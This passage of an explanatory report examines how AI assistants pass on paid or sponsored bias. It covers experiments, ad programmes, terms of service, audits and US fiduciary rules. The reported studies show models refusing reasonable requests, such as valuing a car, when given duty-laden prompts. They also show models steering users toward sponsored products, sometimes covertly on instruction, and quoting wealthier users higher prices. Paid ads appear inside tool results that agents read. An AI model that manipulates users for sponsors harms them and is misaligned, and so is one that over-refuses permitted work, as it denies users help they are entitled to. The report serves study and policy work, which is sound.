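Maier and colleagues repeated all these experiments on ten open models and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The main findings held. The open models recommended the sponsored flight in 17% to 81% of trials, and all ten did so more often for wealthy users, although the difference was statistically significant for only three. The two OpenAI models mentioned payday lending in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. The payday lending counts come from a keyword search, so they could include a few replies that advised against such loans.

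The exact percentages are less reliable, because they depend on another language model to judge each reply. On the same 1,000 replies to the flight question, GPT-4o classed 47% as sponsored recommendations, an open model 65% and GPT-4o mini 71%. Judges disagreed even more about whether a reply had disclosed the sponsorship. In an early run, the judge used up its word limit on reasoning before giving a verdict, and the measured rate was 4.7%. Studies that measure inherited bias this way should use several judges and check a sample of replies by hand.

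The two values of α for GPT-3.5 that Maier and colleagues present as an especially close match, their own 0.81 and the original 0.86, appear to be on different scales. The original paper gives Claude 4.5 Opus an α of 0.00 in a test where it never recommended the sponsored flight, which makes sense only if α is a probability. The 0.81 is the value before σ converts it to a probability, which would be about 69%. The replication is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size.

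The leading companies have since replaced the models that Wu and colleagues tested: GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.5 and later GPT-6 Astra, Claude 4.5 Opus with Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Grok 4.1 with Grok 4.5. The replication covered none of these successors, but it did include two newer Qwen models from 2026. They recommended the sponsored flight in 73% and 81% of trials, so newer models are not necessarily less biased. In the original study, larger or later models treated users much better in the Claude and Gemini families and slightly better in the GPT family, but worse in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families.

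### How people respond to a persuasive assistant

A biased recommendation harms the user only when somebody acts on it. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, ran two preregistered experiments with 2,012 American e-book readers. Each participant browsed a catalogue of 5,495 real titles and picked one to receive. The software randomly marked a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored.

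Some participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books first. The rest talked to an assistant built on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one of the four assistant groups, the assistant listed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally. In the other three, it was told to persuade people to choose sponsored books. One of these three groups saw a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and in another the assistant was also told to hide what it was doing.

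| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat with persuasion, warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Random choice would give 20%. To measure detection, the researchers asked participants whether the system had promoted any books and, if so, which ones. The detection score is the average share of the books each participant named that were really sponsored, with zero for anyone who had noticed nothing.

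Switching from a search page to a chat made no significant difference by itself, but instructing the model to persuade nearly tripled the share of sponsored choices. If 22.4% would have picked a sponsored book anyway and nobody reacted against the sales talk, persuasion changed the decision of about half of the others, which is a rough human counterpart to the pass-through rate. Position affected these readers much less than it affected the shopping agents in earlier experiments, so a personal agent might resist sales talk better than its user but be more easily swayed by the order of a list.

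Only 22.3% of participants in the main persuasion group reported noticing any bias. Those who did were usually right about which books the assistant had promoted.

The models persuaded people partly by neglecting the alternatives. They wrote an average of 67 more words about sponsored books than about unsponsored ones, and they attached caveats to unsponsored books far more often. Conversations with more of these caveats were more likely to end with a sponsored choice, but because the models decided when to use them, Salvi and colleagues can't show that the caveats caused the choices. The models rarely made outright false claims. A personal agent that only stripped the praise from such a reply would keep the thin, discouraging descriptions of the unsponsored books. It would do better to take only the titles and fetch the descriptions from an independent catalogue.

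The results did not differ significantly between the five models. Models differed widely in the flight test, but that may be because its prompt only suggested favouring sponsors, while this one told the models to persuade. With only about 80 people per model in each group, the experiment could also have missed moderate differences.

The study shows that people were steered towards sponsored books, but not that this harmed them. All the books came from readers' lists of the best of the decade, and a sponsored book was on average as good as any other. When participants were offered $1 instead of their book, a similar share of each group kept the book (30% to 39%). After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups and by 1 point in the search group. Participants spent none of their own money, and they might scrutinise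 a pension fund more closely than a free novel. One of the researchers disclosed a research grant from eBay, which did not fund this work.

### Why disclosure helps less than expected

The warning and labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points, but the reduction was not statistically significant. The true effect could be anything from none to a reduction of about 12 points, based on the paper's margins of error. This comparison is also weaker than the others because the researchers recruited the labelled group about two weeks after the unlabelled group finished. Even the largest plausible effect would leave the assistant with most of its influence. The labels did help people identify sponsored books, so many participants apparently knew a book was sponsored and still accepted the assistant's reasons for choosing it.

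Disclosure can also change what advisers say. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) rewarded people for accurately guessing the value of a jar of coins. Each person had help from an adviser who gained if the guess was too high. Advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this interest, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to compensate.

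The researchers proposed two reasons for the exaggeration. Advisers may raise a figure because they expect the listener to discount it, and those who have disclosed a conflict may feel entitled to be less scrupulous. Cain's doctoral dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, adds that disclosure can put pressure on listeners, who now know what the adviser wants and may not like to refuse. It also cites evidence that patients think conflicts of interest affect doctors in general but not their own. Users may make a similar exception for an assistant they use every day.

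In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) reproduced the effect with 97 pairs of strangers. The adviser knew that a large grid contained 409 filled dots, while the other person had to estimate the total after seeing only a small corner. Advisers earned $5 if the estimate was too high and $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high. Their advice was 29 dots too high on average when this incentive was not disclosed and 92 dots too high when it was. People who were told about the incentive trusted the advice less, but their estimates were still 100 dots too high, compared with 14 for people who weren't told.

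The result changed when advisers could refuse the conflict of interest. In a second experiment, they chose whether to be paid for accurate estimates or high ones. Mandatory disclosure reduced the share who chose pay for high estimates from 63% to 33%. Advice improved on average, and the share of people who got close to the right answer rose from 14% to 35%. In a third experiment, there was a similar drop in conflicts when disclosure was voluntary but the person being advised would learn if the adviser had declined to disclose.

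Later work broadly supports the finding about advisers, but the effect on listeners is less certain. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) used estimates of house prices and again found more biased advice with disclosure. Sah repeated the main experiment in 2019 and found the same. Both studies found little or no sign that disclosure by itself changed listeners' estimates or made them less accurate, though in the pooled data, listeners earned less with disclosure.

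Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker, in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020), reply that these experiments often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose, whereas a doctor with a conflict may sincerely believe the advice. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021), ran another coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

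Evidence from medicine is mixed too. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* cites a study in which a Massachusetts disclosure law reduced prescriptions of several kinds of drugs. But after a federal disclosure law took effect, drug companies' average payments to prescribers hardly changed, and the money went to fewer doctors in larger amounts.

These psychological explanations don't all carry over to software. Warning the customer can't make a program with a fixed ranking formula feel entitled to exaggerate. The book experiment partly tests this with language models, since some assistants worked with labels and others without. The labels barely changed how hard the models promoted sponsored books, although some models presented sponsorship as a mark of quality. If sales fell after labelling, the provider could still bring back exaggeration by rewriting its prompt to sell harder until sales recovered.

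The grid experiments suggest that requiring tool providers to disclose who pays them could also lead some to give up the payments so that they have nothing to declare, even if the labels themselves have little effect on users and agents. This is more likely if agents or deployers prefer tools without conflicts, and if "not disclosed" is shown as clearly as "paid".

### Bias without a sponsor

Even when nobody has paid, an agent may favour the product that a sponsor would promote, so a test for inherited conflicts has to account for the agent's existing preferences.

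One such habit is favouring the model's own maker. Dubash and Friedler (2026), in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank AI products for tasks such as coding and mathematics, and compared the rankings with performance on benchmarks. The models placed their own company's products 0.2 positions higher on average than the benchmarks justified, and OpenAI's models did so most. The shift is small, and benchmarks are an imperfect guide to which product suits a user. But if a paid tool promoted OpenAI's products to an agent built on an OpenAI model, a test that ignored the model's own preference would count it as pass-through from the tool.

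The information an agent has about its user has a larger effect. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models access to the profiles or email of 32 invented users and asked the models to recommend flights, health insurance or doctoral programmes. The users varied in finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Within each category, the same 200 options were available to every user at the same prices. The users' requests did not mention their income or wealth, and no prompt mentioned a sponsor.

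Eight of the models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every category with reliable data. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gaps, at $198 for a flight and $284 a month for insurance. GPT-5.5's gaps were $92 and $122. Most of the gap for flights came from recommendations to wealthier users, which averaged $85 more than those the models made with no information about the user. Recommendations to poorer users were $51 below that baseline.

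This could be good service, since people with more money may prefer a direct flight or fuller insurance, but it is harder to defend when the user has asked for the cheapest flight. Given that request, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the gap shrank to about $20. Setting a maximum price in dollars brought it close to zero for most of the capable models, which again suggests that precise instructions work better than general ones.

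Withholding the user's financial details from the agent removed most of the gap, but withholding other details did not. When Priyanshu and colleagues blocked information about employment, GPT-5.5's gap for insurance grew from $122 to $171 a month. Agents could also infer wealth from email. Gemini 2.5 Flash's gap for flights was $175 after it had read two messages but $91 when it had access to the whole inbox, probably because it opened the financial messages first.

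These results make the flight-booking test harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues report no condition without sponsors, so some of the more expensive recommendations to surgeons and executives might have occurred without them. The random choice of airlines rules out a preference for particular carriers, but not a tendency to offer richer people more expensive tickets.

A tester therefore has to compare the agent's answers with and without the tool's bias, separately for wealthy and poorer users. Suppose an agent recommends the more expensive flight to wealthy users in 30% of trials with a neutral tool and 65% with a sponsored one. The sponsor accounts for only 35 of those 65 percentage points. If the figures for poorer users were 5% and 25%, the sponsor's effect on them would be 20 points. A tester who tested only one group would miss that difference, and one who compared wealthy users of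 the sponsored tool with poorer users of the neutral tool would wrongly put the sponsor's effect at 60 points.

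## How deployed assistants earn money and what their terms promise

Deployed assistants earn money from sellers, mostly through advertising, whereas the sponsors in the flight and book experiments existed only in the researchers' prompts. OpenAI says advertisers' payments don't change ChatGPT's answers, while Amazon doesn't tell shoppers what role payment plays in its assistant's recommendations. Outsiders can see where an ad appears and where a purchase goes, but can rarely tell whether money affected a recommendation.

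### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. Advertisers pay OpenAI to show ads to adults on the Free and Go plans, while subscribers to Plus, Pro and the business plans see none. OpenAI states in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that each ad carries a "sponsored" label and appears separately from the answer, and that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you."

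By October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and ChatGPT ads had reached 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. In early December, OpenAI's finance chief put annualized advertising income at $3 billion, up from $2 billion before the holidays (EconoTimes, *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*, 2026). The $3 billion figure is based on a period that included Cyber Monday, so it probably overstates income for a normal year.

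EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how OpenAI picks an ad. Software turns the conversation into search queries and looks for matching ads, and a language model nominates candidates. This process runs separately from the system that writes the reply, whereas in the flight experiment the model that gave the advice also had the sponsors' names in its prompt. The separation covers only OpenAI's own ads, so it would not remove a paid ranking from a tool or web page that the answering model consults.

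*ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, a study by the search-marketing company SE Ranking, reports that in 96.37% of placements, ChatGPT did not cite the advertiser as a source in its answer. The answers mentioned the advertiser's brand 4.44% of the time, according to Search Engine Land. Such rare citations and mentions fit OpenAI's promise. But they would also be rare if OpenAI matched ads poorly, and about one ad in seven had nothing to do with the user's question.

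The same study shows that outsiders can check other promises more easily. OpenAI said in February that during its test, ads could not appear near sensitive topics such as health. SE Ranking found ads on 28.69% of healthcare prompts. OpenAI may have changed the rule since then, or may not count all of those prompts as sensitive, but anyone can enter a question and see whether an ad appears.

### Product results, checkout and the wallet

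ChatGPT also answers shopping questions with a set of products, which OpenAI keeps separate from ads. In April 2025 OpenAI said it took no payment for placing products and no commission on purchases, TechSpot reported. It later launched Instant Checkout, which let users buy from Etsy sellers within the chat. Purchase fees could bring in new income, and OpenAI said it would not favour these sellers' products, according to Value the Markets' *OpenAI's ChatGPT now lets users buy from Etsy, Shopify*. In March 2026 OpenAI moved back to merchants' own checkouts because Instant Checkout had not been flexible enough, it wrote in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026).

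On 13 November 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its personal agents, called dots, pay with a user's card. Pro subscribers in the United States got it first. *What ChatGPT Wallet means for OpenAI's revenue* (Owen, 2026) says OpenAI initially takes no cut of these purchases, and cites a CNBC report that a new revenue stream could follow.

OpenAI's public wording about product results has varied. One version of its help article says that results are not "influenced by any OpenAI partnerships". Another version, OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, omits that phrase and says only that product results "are not ads", which would still be true if partners got better positions. The difference doesn't show that they do, and an editor may just have shortened the text.

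Those partners supply much of the information. *ChatGPT Shopping Results Lean Hard On Product Feeds* (Southern, 2026) reports that ChatGPT has been drawing more of its picks from product data that merchants send directly or through Shopify, Salesforce or Stripe. *Shopify becomes OpenAI’s first e-commerce partner with ChatGPT Ads integration* (Nichols, 2026) reports that Shopify merchants have also been able to buy ChatGPT ads through a Shopify integration since September 2026. Shopify therefore supplies data for the unpaid results and helps merchants buy the ads that appear near them. No published evidence shows that buying ads improves a merchant's unpaid ranking.

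ChatGPT may also add labels such as "Most popular" to products. OpenAI says that the model writes these labels, sometimes from other companies' data, and that they are not verified. Such a badge strongly influenced the shopping agents in the mock-shop experiment, so sellers would have a reason to influence the underlying data if they could.

### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

Amazon's Buy for Me, launched in April 2025, buys products from other companies' websites without the shopper leaving the Amazon app. In May 2026, Amazon merged it into Alexa for Shopping, which recommends products using a customer's shopping history, preferences and audio data. Amazon could profit from these recommendations because it sells both its own products and advertising. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that Amazon doesn't tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's products against alternatives, or whether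 advertising relationships affect the result. They infer from these incentives that the agent might steer users, but they don't report a case of it.

Google earns money from ads in its AI search products. According to Maier and colleagues, it has shown ads in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, on desktop computers since May 2025 and had added eleven more countries by that December. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* reports that Google's AI Mode, a conversational form of search, cited the advertiser in 11.53% of ad placements, compared with 3.63% for ChatGPT. This doesn't show that Google sells citations, because a large retailer may advertise on a topic and also be a sensible source for it.

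Anthropic's Claude carries no ads, though Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* predicts this will probably change. Without ads, an assistant's maker has one fewer direct conflict of interest, but users can still inherit conflicts from any shop, comparison site or review page the assistant consults.

### One purchase from question to payment

OpenAI's help article gives the example of someone looking for a funny dog costume. The table traces that request through the companies involved and separates payments documented in the sources from those that are only possible.

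| Step | Outside companies | Documented payment | Possible payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT gathers product data | Shopify, Stripe, Salesforce, merchants | None for placement | Merchants pay a data provider for better listings |
| ChatGPT reads reviews and other pages | Publishers | Affiliate fees on some pages | Undisclosed payments for praise |
| ChatGPT ranks the costumes | None | None; OpenAI says the results are not ads | Partners pay for a better rank |
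| An ad appears below the answer (Free and Go plans) | Advertiser | Advertiser pays OpenAI | None needed |
| The user pays on the merchant's site | Merchant, Shopify | No commission for OpenAI, as of April 2025 | A referral fee to OpenAI |
| Or a dot pays through the wallet (US Pro plan) | Merchant, American Express, Mastercard or Visa | No cut for OpenAI at launch | A later transaction fee |

OpenAI's *Shopping from Shopify merchants in ChatGPT* mentions that Shopify already offers merchants order attribution, which records where a sale came from. This suggests that a referral fee would be technically easy to add, but nothing indicates that OpenAI charges one.

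In ChatGPT Wallet, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026). The card network then issues a substitute card number, so neither the agent nor the shop receives the real one. These steps protect the user against theft and mistaken orders, but they don't show why the agent chose this costume over a cheaper one.

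Affiliate fees on web pages are the best-documented route to an inherited conflict here. Owen's article about the wallet, for example, recommends two books on money and investing through Amazon links and discloses that the site may earn a commission. An agent that read the page for someone who wanted an investment book could repeat the recommendation without the disclosure, even though its own deployer would earn nothing.

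SE Ranking found that one comparison site, BestMoney, bought at least 13.56% of all the ChatGPT ads in its data. BestMoney probably earns that money back from the financial companies it lists, though this is an inference from how such sites usually work. If so, a user who asks about loans and clicks the ad goes from an answer that OpenAI calls independent to a ranking with its own conflict of interest, like the rankings on LendEDU. An agent that followed the same link would face the same problem.

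### How a tool could declare a payment

As the opening section explained, MCP's tool definitions have no field for a provider's income. According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, there is also no standard mechanism for disclosing developers' and deployers' conflicts of interest.

OpenAI describes the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which it uses for shopping, as a way for merchants to share product feeds and promotions. In its March announcement, OpenAI does not mention any declaration of who paid for a recommendation.

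A provider can still write "we earn a commission" in a tool's description or results, but an agent can't reliably filter tools by that sentence because providers word it differently or leave it out.

Ads already reach agents through tools. *Ads for Agents* (2026) measures live MCP servers that place ads in the results they return, along with the labels and links on those ads. ChatGPT shows ads below a finished answer, whereas these ads are in the material a model reads before it answers. This is the closest evidence yet that the first half of an inherited conflict, in which paid content reaches the agent, exists outside the laboratory. Whether the user is affected depends on the pass-through rate, since an agent may ignore an ad it has read.

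### What the terms of service promise

OpenAI makes its promise of independent answers in announcements and help pages. The contract that a user accepts is more cautious. Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, a project for Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative, surveyed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok on 19 April 2026. Greenwood looked for four possible positions:

- The company expressly denies being the user's agent or fiduciary.
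- It doesn't deny this but shifts risk to the user through warnings and limits on liability.
- It is silent on the matter.
- It expressly accepts duties such as loyalty, care and disclosure of conflicts.

For both free and paying users, the terms of all four products shifted risk to the user, and none of the companies expressly accepted a duty of loyalty. OpenAI and xAI also state in their business agreements that they are not the customer's agents.

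The warnings cover the situations in which biased advice would do the most harm. Anthropic tells users to confirm outputs independently before relying on them and bars them from relying on Claude to buy or sell securities. OpenAI's users agree not to treat answers as a substitute for professional advice, and Google's terms give a similar warning that names financial advice. Anthropic limits its liability to the greater of $100 or the last six months' payments, and Google limits its liability to the greater of $200 or a year's fees. In the fund example, a user on a free plan who lost $250 a year would exceed both limits within the first year, and so could not recover the full loss under these terms even if a court held the company responsible.

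These terms don't show that the assistants are disloyal, because companies write them to limit lawsuits of every kind and may treat users better than the contract requires. Greenwood also found that providers of legal software often accept limited duties as a law firm's confidential agent, because lawyers need this to protect their communications with clients. Accepting some duties is therefore commercially possible where customers insist.

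A deployer that builds an agent on another company's model could offer duties such as loyalty in its own contract. Greenwood's version of loyalty forbids recommendations "influenced by vendor compensation without disclosure". For inherited conflicts, the contract would have to specify whether this includes compensation that goes to a tool's provider and not to the deployer. Otherwise the deployer could keep its promise and still pass on a paid ranking.

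### Testing an agent against a contract

Greenwood also built a test of whether an agent keeps such a contract. The agent's prompt contains its duties and the user's instructions, such as a spending limit and a list of approved shops. The agent answers 47 requests, 40 from consumers and seven from businesses. The test uses seven fixed rules to check for specific behaviour, such as asking for confirmation before a purchase, and a language model to compare each answer with a description of the right one.

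In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old model, passed this judge's review in 33 of the 40 consumer scenarios and all seven business ones. It asked for confirmation wherever it should have. The seven failures were all refusals of reasonable requests. When asked what a 2018 Honda Civic was worth, it said valuations were outside its authority, and it turned down a request for a restaurant on similar grounds. A prompt full of duties can apparently make an agent too cautious to be useful.

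The results are weak evidence about conflicts of interest, because only three scenarios tested the conflict rule. The agent passed all three, but an agent that gave in to a commission half the time would still pass all three one time in eight. One of the passes is also doubtful. The reference answer to a request for a television disclosed affiliate ties. GPT-4o mini recommended three televisions without mentioning any such ties, yet it passed the conflict rule, and the judge gave it a bare pass of 0.50.

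In another scenario, such a check misses a conflict. A user asks which project-management tool to sign up for, and the model answer discloses a 5% commission from one vendor. The automatic rule's data contained no sign of this commission, so in December 2025 the rule recorded a pass with the reason "No compensation detected". Greenwood later corrected the software to mark such cases as not applicable. A deployer that searches its own records for payments could make the original mistake with an inherited conflict, because the payment would appear only in the tool provider's accounts.

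The project doesn't test inherited conflicts directly. The agent called no real tools, and the commissions in Greenwood's sample scenarios go to the agent's own side. But the software is open, so a researcher could add a paid comparison tool and keep the rest.

### Audits of live assistants

For *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), researchers at Maastricht and Utrecht universities audited 1,536 answers to real shopping questions from ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews. When ChatGPT recommended products, it expressed a first-person preference, such as "if I had to buy just one", in 79% of answers, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. The recommended products often changed when the researchers repeated a question.

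The ChatGPT and Gemini websites also used different sources for the same question, sharing on average only 5.4% of their source domains, and none in 76.7% of comparisons. A second assistant might therefore provide independent evidence, but two different review sites may still take affiliate fees from the same shop.

The audit also found that, for the same questions, ChatGPT's public website and its API (the connection offered to programmers) shared only 12.0% of source domains. For Gemini, the figure was 14.8%. Most experiments test models through an API, so their results on sponsored advice, including findings of no problem, may not hold for the consumer products.

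This audit and SE Ranking's study both describe what assistants show. Neither measured whether payment changes a recommendation, and neither had the companies' payment records to compare with the answers.

### What outsiders cannot observe

An outsider can collect an assistant's answers, cited sources, ads and prices. The contracts between the assistant's maker and its data suppliers are private, and so are system prompts, ranking formulas and most commission rates. Even advertisers can't see which conversations triggered their ads, according to Search Engine Land. Above all, an outsider can't see the answer the assistant would have given if nobody had paid.

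Unstable answers make the problem worse. If a payment raised the share of answers recommending a product from 20% to 25%, a researcher would need about 1,090 answers with the payment and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual level of statistical significance. That is more answers than in the whole Maastricht and Utrecht audit, for one product and one question. Only the company could switch the payment off to allow the comparison. Across a billion users, a shift of that size could still be worth a lot to a seller.

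Users are also unlikely to report the harm. Someone who buys a decent costume for $30 has no reason to complain about a similar one for $22 that they never saw. Even Schwab's clients, who could see how much cash they held, couldn't tell why they held so much.

For these reasons, the lack of a documented case should change a careful reader's opinion very little. Suppose that someone thinks it equally likely that a given assistant passes on paid bias or doesn't, and that the audits so far would have caught such bias one time in ten. After those audits find nothing, the chance of bias falls only from 50% to 47%:

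0.50 × 0.90 / (0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 1) ≈ 47%

The lack of reported cases of bias is no reason to be more suspicious, because an unbiased assistant would also produce none. A strong link between advertising and recommendations wouldn't prove bias either, because sellers with popular products can afford more ads, and an honest assistant might recommend those products anyway.

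## Fiduciary duty and the best-interest standard compared

None of the four assistant companies that Greenwood surveyed accepts a duty of loyalty in its consumer terms, but US law imposes duties on some firms that give investment advice, regardless of their contracts. An investment adviser, which charges for advice or for managing portfolios, owes its clients a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty of care and loyalty. A broker-dealer, which trades securities for customers and often earns commissions, must meet the SEC's best-interest standard when it recommends an investment to an ordinary customer. Both standards deal mainly with the firm's own conflicts of interest, so they apply less well to a conflict introduced by a tool.

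### What an investment adviser owes its clients

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 does not define a fiduciary duty. *Are Robots Good Fiduciaries?* (Ji, 2017) reports that Congress passed the Act in a hurry after weeks of negotiation over a companion law on investment companies, and that the original text covered only registration, disclosure and fraud. The Supreme Court read the duty into the Act in SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau (1963). The firm in that case bought blocks of shares, recommended the same shares to its clients, and sold its own holdings once the price rose. This was not fraud under the older common law, but the Court held that it violated the Act's ban on fraud by advisers and that the SEC did not have to prove any client lost money.

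The SEC explained its view of fiduciary duty in *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019), which also covers robo-advisers. The duty has two parts, care and loyalty.

Under the duty of care, an adviser must give advice that is in the client's best interest, seek the best overall terms when it chooses a broker for the client's trades, and monitor the client's investments as often as the agreed relationship requires. It must reasonably understand the client's finances, experience and goals, and investigate an investment well enough that its advice is not based on materially inaccurate or incomplete information. Cost is only one of many factors, so an adviser may recommend an expensive fund if other features outweigh the price. An adviser that picked the cheapest fund without further analysis would not meet its duty. An instruction to choose the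 cheapest option worked well in the flight-booking test, but an adviser's agent would need more than that.

The duty of loyalty forbids an adviser to put its own interests ahead of the client's. An adviser may keep a conflict of interest if it discloses the conflict fully and fairly and the client gives informed consent. Under these conditions, for example, it can lawfully collect revenue sharing from a fund it recommends. In its draft interpretation of advisers' fiduciary duty, the SEC said that advisers must "seek to avoid" conflicts. After some commenters asked what that meant, the SEC changed the final version to require advisers to "eliminate or at least expose" conflicts, which it considers consistent with the earlier wording.

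Disclosure has to be specific enough for the client to understand the conflict and decide whether to accept it. An adviser that already receives a payment can't just say that it "may" receive one. The SEC brought a case against the Robare Group, an advisory firm, over this kind of disclosure. If a conflict is too complex or extensive to explain to a retail client, the adviser has to eliminate it or reduce it until it can be explained clearly. Even when the client consents to a conflict, the recommendation must still be in the client's best interest.

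An adviser can obtain consent without checking that a particular client understood the disclosure, unless it knows or should know that the client did not. A client can consent by staying with the adviser after receiving its brochure. This may not protect clients much, because in the book experiment described in an earlier section, many readers who could identify the sponsored books still chose them.

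### What a broker-dealer owes its customers

The SEC's *Regulation Best Interest*, adopted in 2019 alongside the interpretation, requires a broker-dealer to act in a retail customer's best interest when it recommends a security, an investment strategy or a type of account. A broker-dealer satisfies the rule by meeting four obligations, which eCFR's *Regulation best interest* sets out in full:

- **Disclosure.** Before or at the time of the recommendation, the firm tells the customer in writing about its role, its fees, any material limits on what it may recommend, and the material facts about its conflicts of interest.
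- **Care.** The firm uses reasonable diligence, care and skill to understand the risks, rewards and costs of what it recommends. It needs a reasonable basis to believe that the recommendation suits this particular customer and does not put the firm's interest ahead of the customer's.
- **Conflict of interest.** The firm has written procedures to identify its conflicts and either disclose or eliminate them. It must go further with some kinds, described below.
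- **Compliance.** The firm has written procedures to make sure that it follows the rest of the rule, and enforces them.

The conflict obligation is strictest about employees' incentives. If a payment tempts an individual broker to put their own interest or the firm's ahead of the customer's, the firm must disclose and mitigate the conflict. It must also eliminate sales contests, quotas and bonuses that reward sales of specific securities within a limited period. If the firm recommends only certain products, such as its own funds, it must disclose that limit and prevent the limit from leading to recommendations that put the firm's interest ahead of the customer's.

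The best-interest rule's duty to mitigate conflicts applies to incentives for "a natural person", so it covers a salesperson's bonus but not a program that ranks products. If a broker-dealer replaced its salespeople with an AI agent, most of the remaining conflicts would be the firm's own, and the rule generally lets a firm keep such conflicts if it discloses them. The care obligation would still forbid recommendations that put the firm's interest first, but the customer would lose a safeguard that the SEC designed for human brokers.

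### How the two standards differ

The fiduciary and best-interest standards are similar in that neither requires a firm to ignore its own interests. SIFMA's *Regulation Best Interest*, a summary by the securities industry's trade association, notes that the SEC chose not to require brokers to act "without regard to" their own interests, as the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act phrased it. The SEC also dropped a statement that advisers must put the client's interest "first" and wrote instead that they must not subordinate it to their own.

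| | Investment adviser | Broker-dealer |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | All clients, including institutions | People who use a recommendation for personal, family or household purposes |
| When the duty applies | Throughout the relationship, within its agreed scope | When the firm makes a recommendation |
| The firm's own conflicts | Eliminate them, or disclose them and obtain informed consent | Eliminate or disclose them |
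| Employees' incentives | Same rule as for other conflicts | Mitigate them, and eliminate time-limited sales contests and similar rewards |
| What a customer can sue for under the federal standard | To cancel the contract and recover fees, but not damages | Nothing |

An adviser that manages a portfolio for a yearly fee has to keep reviewing it. Regulation Best Interest creates no such continuing obligation, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. But the difference depends partly on what the customer has bought. An adviser that sells a single financial plan for a one-off fee is unlikely to have a duty to monitor it. A broker that agrees to monitor an account implicitly recommends holding each investment it leaves in place, and the rule also covers those recommendations, according to SIFMA's summary.

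The broker's rule is stricter on employees' incentives. Regulation Best Interest forbids certain sales contests, whereas the SEC's interpretation lets an adviser address any conflict by disclosing it and getting the client's consent, provided the client can understand the conflict. The adviser's standard is stricter on consent and the continuing relationship.

Customers have little power to enforce either standard themselves. In Transamerica v. Lewis (1979), the Supreme Court held that clients can sue under the Investment Advisers Act to cancel an advisory contract and recover their fees, but not to claim damages for bad advice. Regulation Best Interest gives customers no right to sue. They can still bring claims under state law or for breach of contract, and disputes with brokers usually go to arbitration. The SEC has more power, and can bring one kind of fraud case against an adviser by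 proving negligence rather than intent to deceive.

An adviser also can't use its contract to escape its fiduciary duty. The SEC treats a general waiver as inconsistent with the Act, even if the client is sophisticated. It sees few if any circumstances in which an adviser could properly ask retail clients to give up claims they can't legally waive. A registered adviser that copied the general assistants' limits on liability would therefore run into trouble.

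### Stricter rules for some retirement advice

Retirement savings also fall under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), which the Labor Department administers. Under ERISA, a fiduciary who advises on a workplace plan can't accept payments that create a conflict unless an exemption permits them. One broad exemption, PTE 2020-02, allows several kinds of compensation if the adviser meets its conditions. Plan members can also sue a fiduciary under ERISA, which gives them a stronger remedy than either SEC standard does.

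Legal protections are weaker for individual retirement accounts (IRAs), which people hold outside their employer's plan. *Texas District Court Vacates DOL Fiduciary Rule*, by the retirement consultancy October Three, explains that the part of ERISA covering IRAs imposes no statutory duties of loyalty and prudence on their fiduciaries and gives the Labor Department no authority to regulate their service providers.

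Everything depends on who counts as a fiduciary. Under a test that the department wrote in 1975, a person who gives investment advice for pay is a fiduciary only if all five of these conditions hold:

1. The person advises on the value of investments or recommends buying or selling them.
2. The person does so on a regular basis.
3. The parties have a mutual agreement or understanding about the advice.
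4. The advice will be a primary basis for investment decisions.
5. The person tailors the advice to the needs of the plan or saver.

The second condition excludes much of the most consequential advice. People leaving a job often ask only once whether to move their savings from the employer's 401(k) plan into an IRA. The answer may affect everything they have saved, but someone who gives it once isn't advising on a regular basis.

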